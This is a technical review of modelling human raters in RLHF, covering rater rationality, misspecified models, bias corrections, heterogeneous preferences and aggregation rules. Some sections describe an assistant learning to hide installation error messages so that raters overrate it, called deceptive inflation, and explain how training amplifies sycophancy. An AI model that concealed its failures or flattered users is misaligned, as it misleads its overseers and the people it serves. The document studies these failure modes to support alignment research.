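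The scores also depend on things other than the rater. A higher starting value in RE-PO pushes most of the estimates closer to 1, although a tail of low-scoring raters remains. Huang and colleagues found that the raters with RGPO scores below 0.4 are mainly people who labelled very few pairs. It would be unfair to use either score to decide a contractor's pay or dismissal.

### Ranking, calibration and the trained model

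The clearest success so far is in calibration. Raj improves predictions of held-out human scores, however the data are split. This is also the least surprising success, because most of the improvement comes from knowing each person's average score.

There is more to gain in ranking. Raj's starting point, a pooled reward model, correctly predicts 64% of the choices made by participants who were not in its training data. In PRISM-X, participants' own scores and rankings put about 79% of pairs in the same order. The tasks differ, so the 79% is only a rough guide to how predictable people are, but it suggests that a better reward could predict noticeably more choices. A rationality model can improve ranking only by improving the shared reward, and the PRISM studies don't test whether it does. Liu and colleagues don't compare their reward with a pooled one, and Raj's method leaves the order of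 answers unchanged by design.

The evidence on trained language models comes from MultiPref and is modestly encouraging, but it depends on how automated judges score the answers. A method that gives less weight to raters who disagree with the majority will move the model towards the majority's preferences. If the judge's scores match those preferences, the win rate goes up whether the other raters were careless or wanted something else. Nobody in these experiments asked the 227 raters whether they preferred the new model's answers.

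## What happens when the model of the rater is wrong?

In the models discussed so far, a rater can err only by reporting the opposite of what they mean or by struggling to tell two answers apart. Real raters also skip the end of long answers, trust a confident tone, and judge work they have only partly seen. A developer who fits the wrong model still gets a reward and a reliability score for every rater. How wrong these are depends on the kind of mistake and how many raters share it.

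### How much harm can a small error do?

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) study systems that infer a reward from a person's actions rather than from comparisons. They prove two theorems that seem to contradict each other.

The pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to press a pedal. For any recorded actions, any assumed model of the person, and any tolerance, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation and under every reward. Each recorded action is also this person's most likely one. Yet the squared error in the reward inferred for this person is more than half the largest possible.

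In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter $\theta$ determines which end of the range they prefer. The only recorded choice is 1, so under a model that treats the person as noisily rational, the inferred $\theta$ is close to 1. But suppose people with $\theta$ near 0 are a billion times more likely to pick a number in a tiny window around 1 than the model predicts. The true $\theta$ could then be near 0.

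The optimistic theorem limits the error. Let $\theta^*$ be the true reward weights and $\hat\theta$ the inferred ones. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{true}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{model}})\big],$$

where the divergence compares the person's real behaviour with the assumed behaviour in the situations the person actually meets. The constant $c$ measures how sharply the likelihood falls as the weights move away from their best values. The theorem assumes that $c$ is above zero, a condition called strong log-concavity, which rules out sudden quirks like the one in the example.

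With unlimited data, the bound follows from comparing average log-likelihoods. At the true weights, the assumed model's average log-likelihood is lower than that of a perfect description of the behaviour by exactly the divergence. No weights can give a higher value than a perfect description, so the fitted weights improve on the true ones by at most the divergence. If the true weights are a distance $d$ from the fitted ones, log-concavity makes this improvement at least $\frac{c}{2}d^2$, so $\frac{c}{2}d^2$ can't exceed the divergence. Because this limits the squared error, a divergence 100 times smaller makes the bound on the error only 10 times smaller.

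The theorems are compatible because the pessimistic one starts with the recorded actions and constructs a person to fit them, while the optimistic one averages over the data that a given person would produce. To keep the divergence below 0.01, the window in the example must be so narrow that the person picks a number inside it only about once in 2,000 tries. A longer record would almost certainly reveal the quirk.

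Hong and colleagues also ran experiments on small grid mazes and on Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In one experiment, ten people played Lunar Lander and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the assumed behaviour moved closer to the players' real behaviour. But the reward in each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad.

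The pessimistic construction doesn't work for comparisons of two answers, because it concentrates the raters' deviation from the model in a narrow range of options, and a choice between two options has no such range. The optimistic bound can still be weak. In the Bradley–Terry model with a single reward gap, $c$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of choosing the better answer, so $c$ shrinks quickly as the gap grows. Suppose raters follow the model except that they press the wrong button 1% of the time. A true gap of 1 becomes a fitted gap of 0.98, but a true gap of 6 becomes 4.4.

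A language model's reward also has thousands of weights, and $c$ depends on the direction in which the data are least informative. If the compared answers hardly differ in some feature, a small error in the model of the rater can change that feature's weight a lot. The theorem doesn't cover models that estimate reward and rationality together, because their likelihood isn't log-concave.

### Learning from a biased person

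Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show that a biased person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, and gave the learner the correct model of each. In small random tasks, seven of the eight biases had some strength at which the learner inferred the reward better than it did from a rational person.

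A driving simulation shows why. The driver had one of four possible rewards, so there were 1.39 units of information to learn (the natural logarithm of 4). A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in almost the same way under all four rewards and revealed 0.004 units. A driver who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70 units, because this driver went off the road to overtake if the wish for speed was strong enough.

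A perfectly consistent rater always picks the better answer, whether the reward gap is 1 or 3, so their choices reveal only the order of the answers. A noisier rater makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so their error rate also indicates the size of the gap. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks the choices of a noisy person of this kind reveal the reward completely, while those of a rational person reveal nothing about it. But this benefit depends on repeated labels, which most pairs in preference data lack.

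The learner did much worse when it wrongly assumed that a biased person was noisily rational. Sometimes it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour and keep its initial guess. For instance, a short-sighted person in a maze walks to a small reward nearby because they haven't considered a larger one further away. The learner infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. Across these simulations, using the wrong model reduced the learner's accuracy far more than the biases did.

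A rough model of the bias was often enough, though. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did better than one that assumed the human was noisily rational. This held even when the learner mistook one form of short-sightedness for another.

These were simulated people in small tasks, and nobody has shown an equally large effect for raters of language models. But the same error could arise if, for example, raters read only the first half of long answers. The Bradley–Terry model would treat their failure to penalize mistakes in the second half as evidence that such mistakes don't matter. A model that accounted for this habit would use their ratings as evidence about the first half only.

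### Do people add up rewards?

When raters compare parts of a longer task, there is a further question about what they are judging. The usual assumption is that they add up the rewards within each part. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge by regret, meaning how far the actions fell short of the best possible ones. If the outcome of each action is certain, the regret of a part is

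$$V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{sum of rewards} + V(\text{end})\big),$$

where $V$ is the total future reward available from a situation if one acts as well as possible.

Suppose a coding agent starts from a situation worth 10. In one recording, it makes a quick patch that earns 3 but leaves the code in a state worth only 4. In the other, it carefully restructures the code, which earns 1 and leaves it in a state worth 9. A rater who adds up rewards would choose the patch 88% of the time. The patch has a regret of 3 and the restructuring has a regret of 0, so a rater who judges by regret would choose the restructuring 95% of the time. If the rater judges by regret but the developer assumes the rater adds up rewards, the learned reward will give the restructuring steps credit for benefits that come later.

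Knox and colleagues collected preferences from online workers about a simple delivery task on a grid. The regret model predicted these preferences better than the summed-reward model did, and the policies trained with it tended to serve people's interests better. Knox and colleagues also point out a serious weakness of the summed-reward model, which is that adding the same constant to the reward for every step changes no preference between segments of equal length but can change the best policy. If each step in a maze has a reward of -1 and we add 2, each step now earns 1, and the best policy is never to reach the exit.

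The two models make identical predictions when raters compare two complete answers to one prompt, because both answers start from the same situation and finish the task. The predictions differ when raters judge single turns of a conversation or part of an agent's work. The regret model then assumes that raters can recognise a good step, which is doubtful in work they don't know well.

### When most raters make the same mistake

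A wrong model of the rater does limited damage if raters err in different directions, but more if most of them err in the same direction, for example by favouring confident, long or flattering answers.

Suppose ten raters judge the same 100 pairs of answers. The better answer sounds more convincing in 70 pairs, and the worse answer sounds more convincing in the other 30. Eight raters judge by how convincing an answer sounds, and pick the more convincing one 90% of the time. The other two check the facts, and pick the better answer 90% of the time in both groups of pairs.

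A method like Dawid and Skene's scores raters by how well they agree with the answer that the votes make most probable. In the 30 misleading pairs, that answer is nearly always the confident one.

| Rater | True accuracy | Estimated reliability | Weight of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight | 66% | about 90% | 2.20 |
| Each of the two | 90% | about 66% | 0.66 |

The method swapped the two groups' scores. The weight in the last column is the log-odds of the estimated reliability, which is how much a vote adds to the evidence for an answer. A vote from a rater who was swayed by the confident tone counts more than three times as much as a vote from a rater who checked.

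This can make the result worse than a simple count. Suppose that in one misleading pair, the two careful raters choose the better answer and three of the other eight happen to choose it too. The vote is tied at five each, so pooling would give both answers the same reward. With the estimated weights, the model assigns a 96% probability that the worse answer is the better one.

More labels from the same people would only make the wrong scores more precise. The reliable-majority condition holds in this example, because all ten raters choose the better answer more often than not, but it doesn't guarantee correct choices on the 30 misleading pairs. Letting reliability vary by topic wouldn't help either, because the eight raters also agree with one another on those pairs.

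### From a small shift to a large one

Working conditions could cause a shared error too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, September 2026) suggests that raters under strain, for instance after hours of disturbing material, may favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. A single rationality parameter for each rater can't represent this, because the same person's judgments change over time and shift in a particular direction.

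If a fraction $f$ of labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating answer by $\delta$, the chance across all labels rises by $f\delta$. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with $f$ = 20% and $\delta$ = 15 percentage points. An even split then becomes 53 to 47, which gives the validating answer a reward advantage of 0.12. With a policy penalty $\lambda$ of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of that answer by 3.3.

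Hiring more people under the same conditions doesn't reduce the shift. It may not even reveal the shift, because people who work together tend to judge alike. In another illustration from the same source, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgements of people in the same group. Their votes carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. The uncertainty in the pooled proportion is then about 7 percentage points, so an analyst would probably miss a shift of 3 points.

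The mechanism is sound, but nobody has measured these parameters in preference data. Most of the evidence that annotation work causes strain comes from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present strain's effect on preference labels as a hypothesis to test.

There is better evidence for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found in existing preference data that people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views. They also describe a mathematical analysis by Shapira and colleagues of how training amplifies sycophancy. In that analysis, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends on the covariance between agreeing with the user and the learned reward across the model's answers before training.

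We can see why from the closed form for the best policy. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer flatters the user and 0 otherwise. When the penalty is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, the share of flattering answers changes by about

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(f, r) = \frac{s(1-s)\,g}{\lambda},$$

where $s$ is the share of flattering answers before training and $g$ is how much higher their average reward is. If 20% of answers flatter and their reward is 0.5 higher, a penalty of 1 adds about 8 percentage points. With a penalty of 0.1, the approximation no longer holds. If all flattering answers share one reward and all others share another, the closed form gives 97% flattery.

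Training can make flattery more common even if raters don't like it. If flattering answers also tend to be longer or better written, they will have a higher average reward, and training will produce more of them. Flattery can also become rarer if the answers that contain it are worse in other ways, even when raters prefer the flattering version of an otherwise identical answer.

### Raters who see only part of the work

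Sometimes all raters make the same mistake because they lack the same information. Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can suppress the installation's error messages. If the log shows no output, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried to install the software.

Suppose the rater values a failure with a visible error at −5, a hidden failure at −6, and no attempt at 0. A rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −0.6. With a rationality parameter of 1, this rater will choose the silent log over the one with the visible error 99% of the time. In this example, the assistant learns to hide its errors unless raters think the chance that a silent log hides a failure is above 83%.

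Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better by making raters overestimate it more. Raters who are too suspicious cause the opposite problem, overjustification. If they assume that a silent log means the assistant did no work, it will produce long, unwanted logs to prove that it did.

They prove that deceptive inflation and overjustification cover every case in which partial information misleads training, provided that what happened fully determines what raters see. If a policy is optimal under the learned reward but not under the true one, it must show at least one of these problems when compared with a truly optimal policy that the learned reward ranks lower. The same is true of DPO.

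Rater reliability scores would give no warning, because everyone who sees the same log is likely to make the same choice.

If the developer knows what raters believe when they see each log, training can take those beliefs into account. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the software examples. Ordinary training never found the best policy. Training with the correct beliefs found it in three of the four, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. When the raters' choices determine the true returns up to a constant, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

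But even perfect knowledge of raters' beliefs may not be enough to identify the true reward. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. Raters' choices can then reveal only the average value of these two outcomes, weighted by how likely raters think each is. A reward that strongly favours suppressing errors could fit these choices as well as the true reward does.

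### Corrections for random flips

Some training losses correct for labels that are wrong at random. They use the correctness-channel model, but with one chance $\varepsilon$ of reversal for every label. If $\tilde p$ is the observed share of choices for $y_1$, the share $p$ without reversals follows from

$$p - \tfrac12 = \frac{\tilde p - \tfrac12}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The correction moves the observed share away from one half. The table shows its effect when $\varepsilon$ is set to 20%, including two cases where the mistakes aren't random.

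| What affected the labels | Share for $y_1$ without it | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of labels reversed at random | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| $y_2$ is wrong but sounds more confident | 90% | 26% | 10% |
| The answers are equally good, but $y_1$ flatters the user | 50% | 60% | 67% |

The correction is exact in the first row but increases the error in the others. If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the correction cannot change which answer has the majority. Label smoothing is more conservative because it pulls shares towards one half. With the same $\varepsilon$, it would turn the 26% in the second row into 36%, and the wrong answer would still be ahead.

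A reward network that learns from many pairs can do better than this table suggests. Random mistakes cancel out across similar answers, so a few reversed labels do little harm. Mistakes don't cancel when raters wrongly favour confidence or flattery, because the network can learn those features as easily as quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw the same distinction, citing evidence that neural networks often tolerate a lot of random label noise but ordinary training doesn't remove systematic noise.

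### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

A more direct remedy is to look for the bias in each choice. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced a rater's choice. They then give that comparison its own rationality parameter,

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k\,(t - D)\big),$$

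where $t$ is a threshold and $k$ sets how abruptly $\beta$ falls around it. For their larger dataset they used $t = 0.4$ and $k = 30$, which makes the rule close to a filter.

| Estimated probability of bias | Rationality parameter |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.998 |
| 0.35 | 0.82 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.002 |

The estimate depends on the rater's answer as well as on whether the question invites bias. In a well-known puzzle, Linda is a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and most people say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be true. A rater who avoids this mistake keeps a high rationality parameter even though the question misleads most people.

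Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions designed to trigger known biases. They simulated the raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a fixed proportion of pairs. They then trained a reward model, followed by a language model, Mistral-7B, and measured how often the language model answered correctly on the larger dataset.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, $\beta = 1$ for all | Correct answers, adjusted $\beta$ |
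|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same model answered 42.4% of questions correctly before this training. Setting $\beta$ to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every pair was no better than setting it to 1, as expected, because a common $\beta$ only rescales the reward. On a second dataset, basing $\beta$ on the question alone didn't help, because the biased and correct labels for a question then get the same $\beta$ and the reward still follows the majority. The method did little or no harm elsewhere, with a statistically insignificant drop of 0.5 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

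These are large gains, but the experiment makes it hard to tell what the raters contributed. Every question appears in the training data with both possible labels. Which label counts therefore depends largely on the values of $\beta$, which come from the language model that acts as judge. A reward model trained directly on the judge's verdicts, with no rater labels, might have done as well. Horter and colleagues compare their method with fixed and random values of $\beta$, but not with this alternative.

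Someone also has to know which biases to look for. On the larger dataset, the researchers used 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias to find the types on which the judge was systematically wrong, then reversed its scores on those types. They also chose $k$ and $t$ using questions with known answers. The method improved accuracy by more than 80 points on all 21 types of bias that the judge could recognise more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point on the four types where the judge did little better than guessing.

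There is slight evidence that what the model learns carries over to new questions. After training on the smaller dataset, it correctly answered 44.3% of the larger dataset's questions about anchoring (relying too much on the first piece of information), up from 37.7%. But each question had two options, so guessing would have given about 50%.

The method would be harder to apply to ordinary requests. A judge could lower $\beta$ whenever a rater picks the longer answer, but this would also discount raters who need the extra detail. It could lower $\beta$ for raters who pick confident answers, but many of those answers are right, and to tell which ones, the judge would need the factual knowledge that the raters lacked.

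## What if raters want different things?

The methods so far treat a rater who departs from the shared reward as someone who has made a mistake. But a rater may also depart from it because they want something else. Take the extreme case, a careful rater whose tastes are the exact opposite of everyone else's. If the shared reward gap is $\Delta$, this rater's own gap is $-\Delta$, and with a rationality parameter of 1 they choose $y_1$ with probability

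$$\sigma\big(1\cdot(-\Delta)\big) = \sigma\big((-1)\cdot\Delta\big).$$

The left side describes a sincere person with unusual tastes, while the right side describes an adversary who shares everyone's reward and picks the worse answer on purpose. The two sides are equal for every pair of answers, so no number of comparisons can tell these people apart. A reliable majority settles the overall sign of the reward, but it doesn't help here because the majority's reward is the same under both descriptions.

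Suppose that seven raters out of ten favour $y_1$ by 1 and three favour $y_2$ by 1, and that the same split runs through the whole dataset. The raters then choose $y_1$ 59% of the time, and a pooled model fits a gap of 0.37. A model with signed parameters, such as the one in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, gives the seven a parameter of 1 and the three a parameter of −1. It therefore counts a dissenter's choice of $y_2$ as evidence for $y_1$, and fits a gap of 1, the same as if all ten raters had favoured $y_1$ by 1. With a policy penalty $\lambda$ of 0.1, training on this gap multiplies the odds of $y_1$ by 22,000, compared with 42 under pooling.

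Flipping these votes is right if the three raters are saboteurs. If they are sincere, flipping their votes is worse than ignoring them, because their objections then make the developer more confident that the majority is right.

### Milder dissent

Most people who disagree with a majority don't want the opposite of it. Suppose that answers differ only in detail and warmth, that these vary independently and by the same amount, and that reward gaps are small. Seven raters give detail a weight of 1 and warmth 0, while three raters have other weights. With unlimited data and equal numbers of comparisons from each rater, the two methods learn the following rewards, written as (detail weight, warmth weight).

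| What the three dissenters want | Pooled reward | Reward with rationality parameters | Dissenters' parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.87 | 0.85, 0.26 | 0.95, 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 0, 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| −1, 0 | 0.40, 0 | 1, 0 | −1 |

In the middle row, the dissenters care only about warmth. The rationality model gives them a rationality parameter of 0, the same as if they had clicked at random, so warmth disappears from the reward. Pooling instead gives them 30% of the influence, which matches their share of the raters. In the top row, the dissenters partly agree with the majority, so the model treats them as somewhat unreliable and moves the reward closer to the majority's.

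The same problem arises in data labelling. *NUTMEG* (2025) warns that traditional item-response models, which estimate how competent each annotator is, can make good annotators who systematically disagree look like poor ones. Its method estimates separate correct labels for a majority and a minority group. In simulations where any annotator could give spam labels, its competence scores correlated at 0.81 with the true ones, and about equally well in both groups. It overestimated disagreement when disagreement was very rare and underestimated it when it was very common. Some items had too few minority annotators for the method to distinguish dissent from spam.

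Removing suspected spammers beforehand isn't a safe alternative. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) points out that researchers disagree on whether spammers are too random or too predictable, and that genuine annotators sometimes fail attention checks for innocent reasons.

### Strong feelings or careful judgement

People who agree about which answer is better can still differ in how much it matters to them. Choices alone can't distinguish a rater who cares more from one who judges more carefully, but the difference affects which answer counts as better on average. Suppose one rater picks A over B 95% of the time, and another picks B over A 73% of the time. Their log-odds are about 3 for A and 1 for B. Three explanations fit these choices equally well.

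| Rationality of rater 1 | Rater 1's gap | Rationality of rater 2 | Rater 2's gap | Better answer on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 for A | 1 | 1 for B | A, by 1 |
| 3 | 1 for A | 1 | 1 for B | Neither |
| 3 | 1 for A | 0.25 | 4 for B | B, by 1.5 |

In the last row, rater 2 has far more at stake but chooses hastily. A developer who sets everyone's rationality to 1 assumes the first row and gives rater 1 three times as much influence on the average. A developer who attributes all the difference in consistency to rationality assumes the second row, where both raters' stakes count equally. The raters' choices fit both assumptions equally well. So correcting for rationality, which looks like a purely statistical step, also determines how much each rater's stakes count.

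Mistaking a strong preference for careful judgement matters most for people with an unusual need. A student who depends on the Pell Grant may choose answers that mention it almost every time. If the developer attributes that consistency to careful judgement and scales the student's preference down to correct for it, the student's strong need will count the same as other people's mild distaste for reading about grants.

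### The same votes, the opposite answer

Suppose now that everyone has a rationality parameter of 1, so that consistency does measure stakes. Anonymous choices still aren't enough to find the answer with the higher average reward. If 60% of raters favour A by 2 and 40% favour B by 4, A wins a share

$$0.6\,\sigma(2) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) = 0.536$$

of comparisons. The average gap is $0.6\times 2 - 0.4\times 4 = -0.4$, so B is better on average. But a population in which everybody favours A by 0.14 would also choose A 53.6% of the time, and there A is better. A developer who has only the share of votes can't know which population produced it.

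This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A rater who favours B by 2 chooses it 88% of the time, and one who favours it by 4 chooses it 98% of the time, so doubling the strength of the preference adds only 10 percentage points.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide raters into types, each with its own reward. They prove that with at least two answers and two types, no method can learn from anonymous choices how answers rank by average reward, whatever continuous curve connects reward gaps to choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already proved this for raters who never make mistakes.

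Shirali and colleagues also looked for such cases in real opinion data. Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated a reward for each option among Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Pooling ranks options by Borda count, which put the third option first, although each group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. Across 1,519 Pew questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking in 306 cases and the winner in 136.

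All of this assumes that the raters are equally rational. If the 40% in the example actually favour B by 2 and are twice as consistent as the others, they make the same choices as before, but A is now better on average by 0.4. Knowing who gave each label wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

### Two answers from the same person

If we accept that assumption, even a little information about raters can help us tell the two populations apart. A rater who judged the same pair twice, having forgotten the first answer, would repeat their choice 86% of the time in the mixed population above but only 50% of the time in the uniform one.

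Shirali and colleagues use this idea without asking anyone the same question twice. They collect pairs of comparisons, with both comparisons in a pair labelled by the same person, whose identity they don't need to know. They train a model on these pairs to predict how likely one person is to make any two given choices. They then apply the model to two copies of the same comparison, which shows how much choice probabilities vary between raters. This works only if the model generalises well from pairs of different comparisons to pairs of identical ones.

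They use the result to correct DPO. If $m$ is the average reward gap and $V$ is the variance of the gap between raters, the share of votes is roughly

$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V .$$

Standard DPO leaves out the second term. When $m$ is positive, $\sigma''$ is negative, so disagreement among raters moves the vote closer to even and makes the average preference look weaker than it is.

The formula is an approximation around the average, and it becomes poor when raters differ strongly. In our example it reproduces the observed 53.6% only at a gap of 1.4 in favour of B. B is the right winner, but the true gap is 0.4. Training may not reach the 1.4 gap either. DPO starts from a gap of zero, and the fit improves as the gap moves towards A, then peaks at about 0.7 in A's favour. An algorithm that only takes steps that improve the fit would stop there, with the wrong winner.

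The correction did help in a simulation by Shirali and colleagues, where three types of user each preferred a different position on a circle. The policy with the highest average reward favoured the two outer positions. DPO favoured the middle one, but the corrected version of DPO moved to the outer two. Making the correction stronger than the theory recommends brought it even closer to the policy with the highest average reward.

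Linking each rater's labels can also serve goals other than the average. Halpern and colleagues describe two studies in which one comparison per rater couldn't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Under mild conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per rater were enough to identify the whole distribution of rater types. A developer could then choose which combination of people's interests to optimise for.

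### When every type votes on every pair

The best data one could hope for would include a vote from every type of rater on every pair. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO can then find the policy with the highest average reward, provided it uses only the unanimous votes. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward gap of type $u$. Since $\sigma(\Delta)/\sigma(-\Delta) = e^{\Delta}$, the chance that a unanimous panel chose $y_1$ is

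$$\frac{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u)}{\prod_u \sigma(\Delta_u) + \prod_u \sigma(-\Delta_u)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_u \Delta_u\Big).$$

The individual gaps add up, so dividing the total by the number of types gives the average that we wanted.

Suppose a panel has five types, of which three favour A by 2 and two favour B by 4. The sum is −2, so B should win 88% of the unanimous votes. All five choose B on 0.163% of panels and A on 0.022%, which matches the predicted 88%. The method correctly favours B, whereas pooling favours A, but it discards all but about one panel in 540.

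It would be natural to look for a loss that also learns from split votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that there isn't one. With more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any loss that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer with unlimited data must discard every panel that disagrees. (The theorem covers losses that depend on a pair of answers only through the policy and the reference model.)

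The odds of a split vote reflect how far apart the two camps are, not which side's preferences are stronger in total. The odds of three types choosing A and two choosing B, compared with the reverse, depend on the sum of the first three types' gaps minus the sum of the other two's. Combining many different splits could reveal each type's gap, but a policy trained by DPO represents only one gap for each pair of responses, so it can't keep the types' gaps separate.

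They tested the unanimous loss by training Llama-3-8B on HH-RLHF with three simulated types of rater, one preferring long text, one short and one medium-length. The reward model's ranking matched the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. For DPO the figures were 71.7% and 67.4%. But the researchers redrew the three votes on each pair until all three agreed, so no pair was discarded for disagreement, and each label used at least three votes instead of one, which would cost more money in a real project.

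As a practical alternative, they suggest training a reward model for each type of rater, averaging the rewards, relabeling the data with that average and then using DPO. This uses all the votes, but the developer must train and store several reward models.

### A reward for each person

Developers who learn separate rewards may not need to average them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) argues for this using a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of people. One that picks at random in proportion to the votes disappoints everybody about half the time. A system that knows who is asking can give each person the answer they prefer.

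The obstacle is data, because nobody will label enough pairs to train a large reward model alone. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, get round this by letting people share most of the model. The reward for person $h$ is

$$r_h(x,y) = w_h^\top \phi(x,y),$$

where everyone's choices help to learn the features $\phi$ and only the short list of weights $w_h$ is personal. They prove how much data this needs, assuming that people's true rewards have this form and that their weights are varied enough to cover every feature. When individuals give too little data even for that, they group similar people and learn one reward per group. Larger groups make the estimates more stable but describe each member less accurately.

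Barreto and colleagues use the same formula but focus on people who weren't in the training data. A new user compares some pairs of answers, and the system fits that user's weights by ordinary logistic regression, holding the features fixed. In their tests, about 30 comparisons were enough to adapt well, and 10 gave an accuracy of around 70%. Adapting only the last layer of a pooled reward model did no better than leaving the model unchanged. This suggests that a pooled model doesn't learn the features on which people differ, so developers can't simply add personal weights afterwards.

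The users in these tests were artificial, however. Each liked or disliked 13 measurable features, such as length and the number of adverbs, and always chose the answer with the higher total score on them. They never made a mistake, so every difference between them was one of taste. A latent-rationality model makes the opposite assumption and attributes differences to error. Because the artificial users made no errors, the tests could not reveal the danger of treating errors as taste. A real person who misjudges code would get a personal reward that favours faulty code.

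In a test closer to real use, Barreto and colleagues replaced the users with eight or ten existing reward models, each trained on human preferences. The personalised model matched or clearly beat the pooled one in most cases. But they kept only examples on which at least three of these stand-ins disagreed with the majority, so the test contained more disagreement than ordinary data would.

They also prove a bound on how far the error on the training data can be from the error on new people. With a fixed number of raters, collecting more labels from each can't bring the bound to zero, so a developer with a fixed budget should recruit many raters who each label a few pairs. But rationality models need many labels per rater to tell careful raters from careless ones.

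### Protecting the worst-off group

Personalisation doesn't help when one answer has to serve everybody. Instead of the average, a developer might then maximise the reward of whichever group does worst:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_g\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big].$$

Park and colleagues describe MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024), which follows this egalitarian principle. The principle is appealing because it protects the people who would fare worst. An answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average value as an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half, but the max-min rule favors the first because nobody gets less than 2.

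Shirali and colleagues object that comparisons don't contain the information the max-min rule needs. We can infer only differences in reward from choices, so we can add a constant to all of one group's rewards without changing any prediction. Suppose the first group values A at 0 and B at 3, and the second values A at 2 and B at 1. The worst-off group gets 0 from A and 1 from B, so the rule picks B. If we add 10 to both of the first group's values, the worst-off group gets 2 from A and 1 from B, and the rule picks A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem. A max-min rule therefore needs a common zero point that doesn't come from the comparisons, for instance by measuring each group's reward relative to its reward for the answer the model would have given before training.

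The max-min rule is also vulnerable to bad data. In the earlier example of two groups with exactly opposite rewards, if each group's zero is midway between the two answers, the max-min policy picks each answer half the time. This holds whether the dissenters make up 30% of raters or 1%, and whether they are sincere or saboteurs. They can therefore stop the policy from favoring the majority's answer, whereas a signed rationality model would give them negative influence.

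### Voting in the open

A third approach, besides personal rewards and protecting the worst-off, is to treat training as an election among raters and choose the voting rule deliberately. Halpern and colleagues describe one candidate, called a maximal lottery, which picks answers at random, with probabilities such that no other way of picking would win more than half the votes against it. It always picks an answer that beats every other, and if three answers beat each other in a circle by equal margins, it picks each a third of the time. A method called Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards this lottery by having it compete with its own answers, without fitting a reward first.

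The impossibility result still applies to the lottery, which always picks A in the 60–40 example. Researchers measure the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average reward divided by the one achieved, with everyone's rewards put on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, suppose the 60% value A at 0.5 and B at 0, the 40% value A at 0 and B at 1, and everyone has a rationality parameter of 4. The average reward is then 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so choosing A gives a distortion of 1.33.

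Halpern and colleagues report worst-case results by Gölz and colleagues for raters who share a large rationality parameter $\eta$. No rule that uses one comparison per rater can guarantee a distortion below about $\eta/2$, and Nash learning reaches that limit. When the policy is free to maximize reward, the worst-case distortion of pooling grows at least as fast as $\eta$ and possibly as fast as $\eta^2$. The guarantees get worse as raters become more consistent because very consistent choices show which answer people prefer but hardly anything about how much they prefer it.

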